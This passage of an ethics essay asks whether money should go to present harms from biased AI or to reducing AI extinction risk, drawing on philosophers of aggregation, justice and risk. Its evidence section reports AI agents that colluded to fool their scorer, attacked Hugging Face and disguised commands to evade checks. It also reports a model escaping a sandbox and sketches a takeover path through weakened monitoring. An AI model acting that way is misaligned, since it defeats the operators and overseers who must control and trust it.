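The unreliability of these estimates is a better reason to doubt what the money would achieve. If a hundred research teams guess how much their work would reduce the danger, and the ministry funds the team with the highest figure, that team has probably guessed too high. Officials should therefore mark down impressive estimates that rest on weak evidence, such as the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. Present harms can be hard to measure too, such as those from the biased British police software.

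Human extinction cannot have a precedent, because nobody would have survived to observe it. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes rarely wipe out a species like ours, but it is poor evidence about a technology that is only a few years old. The lack of a precedent still justifies suspicion of predictions that rely on long, untested chains of events. Researchers can test the links separately, and in 2026 they had some results.

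### Experts' estimates

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 who answered one version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very large figures. The audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question for the paper, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

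Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it used four wordings and got similar answers, with a median of 10% for one and 5% for the rest. This shows that the answers did not depend much on the wording, but they may still be inaccurate, since people who are good at building AI may be bad at predicting its effects.

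Some individuals give far higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, though the statement cited gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These figures are hard to compare because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a probability means little without a time period and a set of assumptions.

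Language models agree with one another much more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey question. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from 241 independent opinions.

Forecasters consider smaller disasters more likely. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 70%. Such a disaster could still be millions of times smaller than extinction.

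### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

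OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to find ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to find out how the scorer worked, though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had disguised some of their commands to evade a check that, as far as METR could tell, did not exist.

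The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. These limits affect the details more than the main finding that hundreds of agents cooperated against their operators' intentions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI considers its safeguards good enough for release. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never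 did. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and a model may behave differently outside a simulation.

The evidence about biological weapons is less alarming, but also older. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that model the production of a virus. Half could use the internet and leading language models with their safety filters off, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

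So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success from language models. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, their best estimate was that the models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, because models and users' skills are both improving.

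Later evidence is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes from a small trial that neither Reflection's model nor a rival materially helped novices plan a biological weapon. Nobody in that trial worked in a laboratory, and its small sample, with one extreme result, is a weak basis for ruling out an effect.

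### From a break-in to extinction

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, wrote *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) in a personal capacity. She judges that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. More capable models could later join it and weaken the company's monitoring. As staff handed over more work, the agents might come to control the company, and they could seize power if governments and armies depended on its systems.

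The incident is evidence about the beginning of this sequence. Suppose an official had given the hidden operation a 10% chance and each of four further steps a 30% chance, the last being that the agents kill or permanently disempower everyone. She would have put the chance of all five steps happening at about 0.08%. If the break-in persuades her to raise the first figure to 50%, that chance rises fivefold to about 0.4%, but she has learned very little about the other four steps. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they were trying to rule or kill anyone.

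The last step may be the hardest to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people live in scattered places and that some depend less than others on modern infrastructure. A disaster that killed billions and ended civilisation could therefore leave survivors. But the paper also notes that extinction could happen without civilisation collapsing first, and that a low initial estimate does not rule extinction out.

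In 2023, critics could reasonably describe AI agents that conspire against their operators as imaginary, but they no longer can. They can still call extinction speculative, because nobody has a reliable probability for it. That uncertainty does not justify treating the probability as zero, and the claim that it is very small needs its own evidence.

### One arrest and eight billion small chances

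Some critics could accept all these probabilities and still object. Suppose $1 billion could either prevent a number of wrongful arrests or cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, the figure used earlier. Cutting the risk would give each of the eight billion people now alive only a 1-in-100,000 better chance of survival. For someone with 40 good years left, that gain is worth about three and a half hours of life. If a wrongful arrest is as bad for a man as losing a week of life, his claim is almost fifty times as strong as that person's.

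Extinction research has the stronger case in this comparison only if we add up the eight billion small claims, a step philosophers call aggregation. The sum is 80,000 expected lives, but no single person experiences that sum, and the man might fairly object that none of the eight billion has a better claim to the money than he does.

### Curran's argument

The philosopher Emma Curran develops this objection in detail. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a philanthropist called Arthur who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI disaster that would kill them all, and his donation would halve it. The research would save 50 lives in expectation, but Curran argues that Arthur must treat the patients. Her argument has four premises:

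1. Arthur does not always have to do whatever produces the most good, because many small complaints cannot always outweigh a large one.
2. Small complaints may be added together against a large one only if each is strong enough to be "relevant" to it.
3. Research on preventing catastrophe improves each person's prospects only very slightly.
4. A complaint about a tiny risk of death is not relevant to the complaint of someone who will otherwise almost certainly die.

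Curran supports the premise about large complaints with the case of a man lying unconscious on a railway line. A bystander can stop the train, but that would make all the passengers late. Most people think she must stop it no matter how many passengers there are, even if their total inconvenience would be worse than one death.

Relevance explains why numbers matter in other cases. It seems right to save ten people from paralysis rather than one from death, because paralysis is a serious enough loss to be relevant to death. To tell which complaints are relevant, Curran builds on the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's idea that people may give their own interests some extra weight, but not unlimited weight. A complaint is relevant only if someone would be allowed to refuse to bear that loss when bearing it would spare another person the larger one. A passenger may not refuse to be late when being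 late would save a life, so lateness is not relevant to death.

Tiny risks fail the same test. Curran describes a man who sees a child choking across a road. He has to help, even though crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. A resident of Arthur's country who gains a one-in-two-million chance of survival is in a similar position, so her complaint does not count against a patient's.

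Curran says the research changes people's prospects so little because nobody can control the distant future with much certainty. She allows exceptions, such as money left in trust. She also assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive today, so her argument does not depend on denying them moral standing.

### Complaints with and without a discount

So far the comparison has been *ex ante*. An *ex post* view considers the complaints of whoever turns out to be harmed, even if nobody can yet name them. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine, which can either cure Bernard, who will otherwise die, or protect five other people, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the disease and die. *Ex ante*, Bernard's complaint is much stronger, because each of the others has only a one-in-five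 risk. *Ex post*, one person will die whatever happens, so the strongest complaint on each side is against death.

A disaster would kill real people, but even on the *ex post* view, Arthur cannot tell the patients that he expects fifty others to die if he treats them, because the disaster will kill either 100 million people or nobody. Curran discounts each of the 100 million complaints by the probability that the research makes the difference. This leaves each with one two-millionth of the strength of a complaint against death, which she finds too weak to be relevant.

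Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, makes a similar distinction. If a ship carries 1,000 people, lowering its risk of sinking by 0.1 percentage points has a 0.1% chance of saving anyone. Giving 1,000 sick people a medicine that lowers each person's separate risk of death by the same amount has about a 63% chance of saving at least one. Both save one life in expectation, but reducing the risk of AI catastrophe resembles the ship case.

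The result for Arthur depends on when he applies the discount, if he applies one at all:

| How Arthur counts complaints | Patients | Research | He funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts, then ignores weak complaints | 10 | 0 | Patients |
| Ignores weak complaints, then discounts | 10 | 50 | Research |
| Does not discount | 10 | 100 million | Research |

In the last two rows, Arthur counts even a tiny risk of death as a complaint against death when he decides which complaints are relevant. Curran replies that this would make ordinary life impossible. A new flight path over a remote island might save thousands of travellers time while creating a minute risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant. If her complaint counted as a complaint against death, with no discount for its improbability, the travellers' convenience would never be relevant to it, and nobody could fly over the island.

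This is a good reason to discount first, but doing so creates another problem. Suppose a country faces 1,000 unrelated hazards, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people. An official who considers them one at a time could dismiss each as too unlikely, even though there is about a 63% chance that at least one will cause a disaster. Curran acknowledges that her argument would also count against much work on natural disasters. She thinks a plausible theory should support saving the man on the railway line and also *permit* work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

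### When the whole risk is several per cent

Arthur's country faces a one-in-a-million risk, whereas many researchers put the risk from AI at several per cent. Curran replies that the size of the reduction matters, not the size of the initial risk. She is right about a single grant. If it lowers the risk from 5% to 4.999%, each person still gains only three and a half hours of expected life.

A law or a treaty could do much more. If it cut the danger from 5% to 4%, everyone with 40 good years left would gain almost five months in expectation. That gain far outweighs the harm of most wrongful arrests, so a comparison of individual complaints would favour the law without adding up complaints across people. The law would also pass Curran's own test, since few people think anyone must accept a 1% risk of death to spare a stranger an arrest, or even to save a stranger's life. Moreno, who rejects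 aggregation more completely than Curran does, also accepts work on extinction risks when the chance of success is high enough.

The complaint is stronger still against those who create the danger. If one company were about to impose the whole 5% risk, each person could object to losing two years in expectation, leaving aside whether imposing a risk is itself a wrong. With five companies in a race, one company's withdrawal might lower the risk only to 4.8%, because the others would carry on. Each person could then object to that company only for an expected loss of about a month, and to all five together for the full two years. Rejecting aggregation is therefore a weak objection to regulating AI companies, though a serious one to funding another research project.

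People may also have a reason to accept aggregation in advance. Before anyone in Arthur's country knows who will fall ill, funding treatment gives each resident a one-in-ten-million chance of being saved, and funding the research gives each of them five times that chance, so everyone would choose the research for their own sake. Moreno allows such agreements but points out that people alive today would not agree to one that included all future generations, because they would know they were going to lose.

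Disadvantaged people may be in the same position. In the hypothetical country, a migrant claimant has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly losing her payments. If that would be as bad as losing a year of life, her expected loss is more than a month of life. Even $1 billion of safety research would give her an expected gain of only a few hours. She already knows she is in the group that needs the audits, so she has no reason to accept a bargain designed for people who don't know whether they are in that group.

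### Small harms to many people

Critics who reject aggregation may weaken their own case. Suppose face-recognition gates at airports misread darker faces, so that a million travellers each wait ten minutes longer and together lose 19 years. If the money to fix the gates could instead spare an innocent man a year in prison, someone who rejects aggregation would have to spare him, even if a billion travellers were waiting.

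The same reasoning may rank the ministry's welfare audits below malaria nets. The earlier estimate was that about 136 wrongful stoppages are as bad as one child's death. But if losing a year's worth of good life is too small a harm to weigh against a child's death, no number of stoppages could be as bad as one death. Each net only slightly raises a child's chance of survival, but the children's risks are largely independent, so a large programme is almost certain to save at least one child.

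Critics can answer that some small harms add up within one life. A commuter who loses ten minutes every day for ten years loses about 25 days, and nobody has to combine her complaint with anyone else's. Ruth's hundred rejections also amount to one serious loss. This answer works for people whom biased systems harm repeatedly, but not for a million travellers who each wait once.

If relevant complaints can be added together, critics can defend their position in more cases. Thousands of people who each lose a month's benefits could then outweigh one person who loses six months' benefits. But if critics set the threshold for relevance low enough to count very small harms, they will probably have to count some small risks of extinction too. For example, a ten-minute wait is a smaller loss than a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing 40 years.

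The discount can also count against preventive audits. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hidden fault in new welfare software will stop 20,000 people's payments on the same day, and an audit would remove it. In expectation, the audit prevents 200 stoppages. But if officials discount each person's complaint to 1% of its full strength and then ignore weak complaints, they may have to forgo the audit to help one claimant who has certainly lost her payments. Pre-launch audits for rare, serious faults therefore face the same objection as research to prevent an AI catastrophe.

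## Duties of justice and duties of beneficence

Someone who borrows £100 may not refuse to repay it on the grounds that a charity would make better use of the money. Many people think that those harmed by AI are likewise owed something as a matter of justice. A state that wrongly stops a claimant's payments owes her the money, and an employer whose software rejects an applicant because of her illness owes her a fair chance. On this view, research on preventing a catastrophe is a matter of beneficence, however much good it does.

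Philosophers distinguish justice from beneficence. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Beneficence*, describe justice as giving individuals what they are due, and beneficence as involving duties to benefit others. Otteson (2017), in *Adam Smith on Justice, Social Justice, and Ultimate Justice*, explains that Adam Smith drew a similar distinction in the eighteenth century. Smith saw justice as mainly a "negative" virtue, which consists in not injuring anyone, and beneficence as a "positive" one.

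The argument for putting present harms first has three premises:

1. Companies and governments owe it to the victims of biased AI to correct the bias.
2. Preventing a remote catastrophe is only a way of doing good.
3. People must give others what they owe them before doing good with whatever is left.

This argument does not depend on the victims being poor. A rich applicant rejected by a biased program would have the same claim as Ruth, although poor people will have more such claims if biased systems wrong them more often.

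### Rawls and Gilabert on the strength of justice

John Rawls gave the best-known statement of the third premise in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he called justice "the first virtue of social institutions". He argued that just as people should reject a false theory however elegant it is, they should reform or abolish unjust institutions however efficient they are. He thought an injustice was tolerable only when it was necessary to avoid a greater one. On this view, a welfare office may not keep a biased program to save money, even if the savings would pay for something useful. Rawls conceded that he had put the point too strongly.

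Gilabert, in *Justice and Beneficence*, treats this strength as a test that any account of justice should pass. He defines duties of justice as duties to secure people's access to important goods they are entitled to, where there is at least a case for forcing others to comply. These duties have limits. If Federico owes a loan repayment tomorrow and could raise the money only by selling his home and gambling everything at a casino tonight, Gilabert thinks he need not do so.

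Gilabert also counts some duties to help as duties of justice, including easy rescues of people in urgent need. In *Basic Positive Duties of Justice and Narveson’s Libertarian Challenge*, he defends this view against libertarians, who think nobody may enforce a duty to help. His broad definition makes the second premise harder to defend. If a drowning man has a right to an easy rescue, then people whom an AI system might kill could have a right to protection, provided that it is not too burdensome.

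### Barrett's case against priority

In *Social Beneficence* (2022), the philosopher Jacob Barrett rejects the third premise. He objects that philosophers assume justice takes priority over beneficence, though none of the usual ways of distinguishing the two explains why it should. He does not deny that justice is important.

A common view is that people may force others to be just but not generous. A court can make an employer compensate Ruth but cannot make it give to charity. Barrett replies that states do enforce beneficence when enough is at stake. He borrows the philosopher Allen Buchanan's example of taxes for clean air and national defence, which seem justified whether or not anyone has a right to these things. He also thinks a bystander could rightly force an unwilling man to pull a drowning child out of a pond.

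Another idea is that duties of justice are "perfect", so people must fulfil them every time, whereas duties of beneficence are "imperfect" and leave some choice about when and how to help. Barrett imagines that you are on your way to an appointment you promised to keep when an eccentric billionaire offers to give $1 million to effective charities if you stop for a chat. He thinks you should stop, even though the person you keep waiting can complain and no particular beneficiary could have complained if you had walked on. You can fairly answer the complaint by saying that something more important was at stake. Following the philosopher Robert Goodin, Barrett concludes that we can't infer how strong a duty is from how precise it is.

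Rights seem a more promising basis for priority. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick described them as "side constraints", or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of good results. But even he left open an exception for "catastrophic moral horror". Barrett adds that much of what people call justice does not work this way. For example, few people would forbid a slightly less equal distribution of income if it would make everyone's life much better.

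Some philosophers assign justice to institutions and leave beneficence to individuals. Barrett thinks imperfect duties, such as beneficence, need institutions more, because people who can choose when to help find excuses not to, and uncoordinated donors may help one person twice and miss another. A state can collect the money through taxes and plan how to use it. This argument applies well to the risk of catastrophe, which most individuals can do very little about alone.

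A last argument is that justice determines what belongs to whom, so nobody can be generous with someone else's money. Barrett answers with the example of a thief who hacks into a billionaire's account, takes money that would have bought a yacht, and gives it to effective charities. The gift does good even if the theft is unjust and wrong. He then imagines a government that could either compensate citizens whose ancestors it unjustly deprived or do vastly more good for other people with the same money. Barrett claims only that the government faces a real choice that a definition cannot settle, without claiming that it should choose the greater good.

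### Poverty, farm animals and extinction

Barrett also disputes the weaker claim that justice outweighs beneficence in most cases, because institutions can often do enormous good. When he wrote, saving a life in extreme poverty cost about $4,500, while the US government was willing to spend about $10 million, over 2,000 times as much, to save an American life. Philosophers argue about whether rich countries caused this poverty, assuming that the answer decides whether those countries owe anything. Barrett thinks the deaths are reason enough to act in either case.

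Barrett makes a similar argument about the nine billion chickens that Americans slaughter each year, almost all of them from factory farms. Most theories of justice leave animals out. He would still reform the farms, even if the reforms were somewhat unjust because they placed larger burdens on worse-off people.

Extinction is meant to be the clearest case, because even a broad theory of justice has trouble covering it. An injustice needs a victim, and people who never exist cannot be victims. Barrett accepts that a permanent dictatorship would be unjust to the people born under it, and that extinction would usually harm the last generation. But he thinks justice would require only that the risk to that generation be tolerable. Concern for the trillions of people who might follow could justify going much further, for instance by paying for safeguards that let a few survivors rebuild.

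These examples refute the claim that every duty of justice comes first. They give less support to spending the ministry's £10 million on control research, because the research may achieve nothing, whereas in most of the examples the benefit is close to certain. The child will drown without help, and the billionaire will pay if you stop.

### A narrower defence of priority

A critic could give up the general claim and defend a narrower one about debts. Returning money that the state wrongly withheld is more like repaying a loan than like making incomes a little more equal. Suppose the ministry owes £10 million because it wrongly stopped 20,000 payments of £500 each. On the earlier estimate, spending that sum on malaria nets would save about 2,500 children. If that entitled the ministry to keep the money, it could do so again next year for the same reason, and claimants could never rely on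 their right to be repaid.

The critic can still allow an exception for catastrophe, but only if withholding the money is necessary to prevent one. A modern state will seldom need to do so, because it can pay a £10 million debt and raise the money for research from people it owes nothing.

Giving priority to rights also avoids some alarming conclusions about the poor. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that utilitarianism seems to put improving the distant future ahead of any duty to people who are badly off now. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that utilitarians might have to defend moving money from the poor to the rich, because the rich earn higher returns on their wealth and faster growth might benefit far more people in the long run. Mogensen notes several doubts about this, including evidence that inequality slows growth. But someone who thinks poor people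 have a right to their income can object to the transfer even if Cowen is right about growth.

### From what is best to what people must do

Longtermists might reply that when the stakes are high enough, even rights and debts hardly matter. Greaves and MacAskill used this kind of argument to move from the claim that improving the far future is best to the claim that people ought to do it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen calls their assumption the Stakes Principle and argues that it is false.

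He begins with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon that resembles Curran's man on the railway line. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Many people think the station must rescue him, no matter how many viewers would have their World Cup match interrupted by the rescue.

Yet saving the broadcast might produce the better outcome. Relieving a large group of people of slightly milder pain would be better than relieving Jones, and relieving a much larger group of still milder pain would be better again. After enough of these steps, sparing a huge audience an interruption would be better than sparing Jones his shocks. If the station must rescue him anyway, then a great deal of value can be at stake without anyone having a duty to produce it.

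Mogensen finds it extremely implausible that anyone should save one dying patient instead of vaccinating a whole population if the vaccine would save millions, so he does not conclude that an identified victim always comes first. His view here gives less support to critics of AI safety than Curran's does. However, a mass vaccination is almost certain to save somebody, unlike a grant for AI control research.

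His main argument concerns choices that affect who will exist. In his example, Hiroko has an infection, and if she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes for the example that blindness lowers well-being, and he agrees that waiting would be better. But the blind child could not complain, since that child would otherwise never have existed. Most people think Hiroko may have a blind child rather than none, and may also have no child rather than a sighted one. Mogensen thinks anyone who says she *must* choose the sighted child over the blind one has to explain why, and he finds no explanation that works.

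Policies aimed at the far future also change who will be born. If Hiroko has no duty to wait, governments may have no duty to replace one future population with a happier one, even though doing so would be vastly better.

To explain how this could be, Mogensen uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that can *justify* an act and reasons that can *require* it. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to save a stranger at great risk to yourself. You may also stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk. But you may not skip the lunch to play video games. Saving the stranger can therefore justify breaking the promise, but it cannot require you to give up the video games. Mogensen suggests that the happiness of people who might be born gives us the same kind of reason.

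If he is right, officials don't have to put the far future first, but they may be allowed to. A reason that can excuse a broken promise might also excuse the ministry from some of its weaker duties. His argument also has little bearing on extinction in the near future, which would kill eight billion people who already exist.

### Is the risk itself an injustice?

The second premise treats preventing an AI catastrophe as a kind of charity. That would be a fair description of protecting people from asteroids, because no one is responsible for an asteroid strike. But identifiable companies would build a dangerous AI system, under governments that allowed them to. If it killed people, the victims would have a complaint of justice even on Smith's narrow view, because someone would have injured them.

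It is harder to say whether a company wrongs people by endangering them if no harm results. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but Häggström, writing in August 2025 about the coming release of GPT-5, pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

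Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss a case from Chandler, Arizona, where residents in 2018 slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that a company was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother said, "They didn’t ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." None of the protesters had been physically harmed, but their complaint still seems reasonable.

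Philosophers differ on why imposing a risk on someone can wrong them. Aaron James thinks people have a basic interest in controlling the dangers they face. Rahul Kumar holds that everyone is entitled to expect others to keep risks within acceptable limits, and that a drunk driver violates this expectation even if he hits nobody. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap in someone's path, because the risk-taker removes safe options and claims an authority over that person's life that he does not have. Maria Paola Ferretti also appeals to the loss of safe options but sets aside the question of authority.

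Maheshwari and Nyholm think Ferretti leaves out an important reason many risks are unjust, which is that one party can decide, at will and with impunity, how much danger another faces. For example, companies moved their tests to Arizona to avoid stricter rules in California, and no law required them to consult the residents.

On all of these accounts, people have a complaint against a company that builds an AI system with a serious chance of killing them. Nobody can avoid the danger by refusing to use the product. The accounts differ on the remedy. If the wrong is unchecked power, an independent regulator that could stop the company would remove much of it, even before the technology became safer. If the wrong is the loss of safe options, only lowering the risk would help.

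### Everyday risks and the problem of consent

Almost everything people do imposes some risk on others. A careful driver might kill a pedestrian. Häggström observes that even crossing a street could conceivably set off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, though he would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance of that. A principle that forbade imposing any risk without consent would therefore forbid almost everything people do.

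Driving is acceptable partly because people who use the roads impose similar risks on one another, take precautions, and share the benefits. This defence does not apply well to AI companies, because a farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable risk on the staff of a laboratory in San Francisco and may gain little from what they build.

If everyone had to consent to a risk, one person could block any dam or power station, but without a veto some people would bear risks they hadn't agreed to. Häggström takes this problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks going ahead without such consent looks like "an injustice against all of us".

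A society could also set a limit on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving them all would be about 49%.

None of this will persuade someone who thinks AI is no more dangerous than crossing a street. But anyone who puts the danger at several per cent has good grounds for calling it an injustice. Duties of justice then apply to both bias and catastrophe, so the rule that justice comes before beneficence no longer ranks bias first. Officials would have to compare the two injustices, as Rawls's exception for avoiding a greater injustice already implies.

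Calling the risk an injustice also affects who should pay to reduce it. If companies wrong people by endangering them, the companies should stop or make their systems safe at their own expense. A public grant for control research might spare them a cost they ought to bear. The argument therefore supports regulating AI companies more strongly than it supports giving the £10 million to researchers.

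### Developers, governments and donors

The company that sold the screening program has the clearest duty to Ruth. If correcting the program would cost £10 million, the company may not donate that money to AI safety research instead, even if the donation would do more good. Gilabert allows that a duty can be stricter when the person who has it is to blame for the loss. If the company also builds highly capable models, it has a further duty not to put everyone in serious danger. It can usually fulfil both duties by keeping unsafe products off the market. That may be expensive, but a company has no right to profits that depend on wronging people.

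A government that used biased welfare software owes repayment to the claimants it wronged. It also has a duty not to wrong future claimants, which it could meet by auditing the software. It could instead switch the software off and let caseworkers decide, provided they made fewer mistakes and did not delay payments. The £10 million would then be free for other purposes.

Governments also have to protect people from wrongs that others commit, such as discrimination by employers and recklessness by AI companies. Duties like these are often imperfect. In Gilabert's example, a government must create health programmes that do not yet exist but may choose among several possible ones. Once the ministry has repaid its debts, the priority of justice does not determine how it should divide the rest between audits and control research, because both can protect people from injustice.

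If a donor who caused neither harm gives £10,000 to a legal fund for applicants like Ruth, she helps victims of injustice, but the companies owed them something and she did not. She could give the money to control research or malaria nets instead without denying anyone something she owes them. This would change if her fortune came from shares in the screening company. Young would also say that she shares responsibility for unjust structures she takes part in. On Gilabert's broad view, she may have duties of justice to the destitute, though these would favour malaria nets over audits of hiring software. The argument from what people owe is therefore weakest against private donors such as Open Philanthropy.

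## Equality as a relation between people

A welfare claimant may receive every pound she is entitled to and still be subject to officials who read her bank statements, score her honesty in secret and never have to explain themselves to her. Relational egalitarians think her position is unjust because, for them, equality requires people to relate to one another as equals, free of domination and inferior status. They therefore object to comparing harms only by how much well-being people lose, even if the comparison gives extra weight to the worse off.

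### Anderson, Scheffler and Kolodny

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson started much of the modern debate with *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). The paper criticised luck egalitarians, who think justice should compensate people for misfortunes they did not choose, such as being born with little talent. Anderson objected that a state following this rule would base citizens' claims to help on their inferiority to others, and could abandon people ruined by their own recklessness. Movements against racism, sexism and caste had instead opposed social orders in which people of higher rank could command, exclude and despise those below them.

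Anderson concluded that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community whose members relate to one another as equals. Money still matters, because someone who owns nothing may have to obey whoever feeds her. Anderson would guarantee everyone what they need to escape oppression and take part in society as an equal citizen, including food, medical care, education and spaces where others cannot watch them. She would not guarantee free card-playing lessons, because being bad at cards does not make anyone a subordinate.

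In Anderson's account, domination means living at the mercy of someone else's will, and it can exist even under a contract that both sides signed. It depends on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes as "power without accountability or democratic control". Kong's *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (2025) takes two other forms of inferior status from Anderson's later work. A group has low esteem if public stereotypes mark its members as deserving contempt, and low standing if institutions routinely give their interests less weight. These inequalities have to be lasting and systematic, so one employer's dislike of green eyes would not create a hierarchy.

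Samuel Scheffler thinks equality requires more than the absence of domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and others model a society of equals on relationships such as friendship and marriage, in which both people have equal power to shape the relationship and their interests count equally in joint decisions.

Niko Kolodny tries to show that inferiority is a distinct kind of wrong. He defines it by differences in power, authority or regard, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Pecking Order* (2024). In *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022), he argues that people's rights against interference and their interest in better lives do not fully explain many of our ordinary complaints about how others treat us. He attributes the "stubborn residue" that remains to a claim not to be another person's inferior. Kolodny (2024) admits that no single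 example proves this and that the case for it is cumulative.

### The objection to a single scale

Applied to AI, the relational objection has three steps:

1. An opaque risk score or constant surveillance is wrong partly because it makes some people others' subordinates.
2. That wrong is not an amount of lost well-being.
3. A ranking of harms by total or weighted well-being therefore leaves it out.

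Suppose a welfare office gives a claimant, Amina, a secret fraud score. She can't correct mistakes in it, and officials can look into her finances whenever they like. Anderson thinks people are equals in discussion only if others have to listen to their arguments and respond, but Amina can't dispute the score because she has never seen it. Naudts (2024), quoted by Kong, writes that marginalized groups are generally left "without any actionable tools to meaningfully contest" the choices behind such systems.

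The claim about subordination is much more convincing when a system monitors only some groups, and when nobody independent can overrule it. Secrecy alone does not make anyone a subordinate. Banks don't tell customers how they score card payments for fraud, but they score rich customers' payments too, and a customer can often unblock a card with a phone call.

Making such a system more accurate may not help. Fish and Stark (2022), in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*, describe a simple model of a hiring market that satisfies existing measures of fair distribution even though the relations between people in it are unequal. *Not all biases are bad* similarly argues that a medical algorithm can undermine equal respect among patients whether or not it is biased in the technical sense. Amina, like Ruth, needs an explanation and an appeal as well as better error rates.

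### Birhane's relational ethics

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane also calls her approach relational, but she starts from a view about knowledge. She set out an early version with Fred Cummins in *Algorithmic Injustices* (2019) and developed it in *Algorithmic injustice* (2021). She criticises a "rational" tradition in Western thought, in which a detached observer seeks universal laws. Her alternatives include ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophy which holds that people become who they are through their relations with others, and Black feminist thought, which treats experience of oppression as the most reliable source of knowledge about it.

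Birhane wants work on algorithms to start from the people they harm most. In her view, developers should ask what a product is for, who benefits from it and whom it harms before they ask whether a dataset is representative. She also wants developers to put understanding before prediction. Suppose the staff of an office learn from a program that claimants from one district often make mistakes on their forms. Staff who care only about prediction will send investigators there, but asking why the mistakes happen might reveal that the form is available in only one language.

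She also argues that classifying people changes the world it is supposed to describe. For example, a program that predicts who is employable helps determine who gets a job. In her view, nobody can remove bias permanently, because ideas of fairness change and the inequalities behind the data continue.

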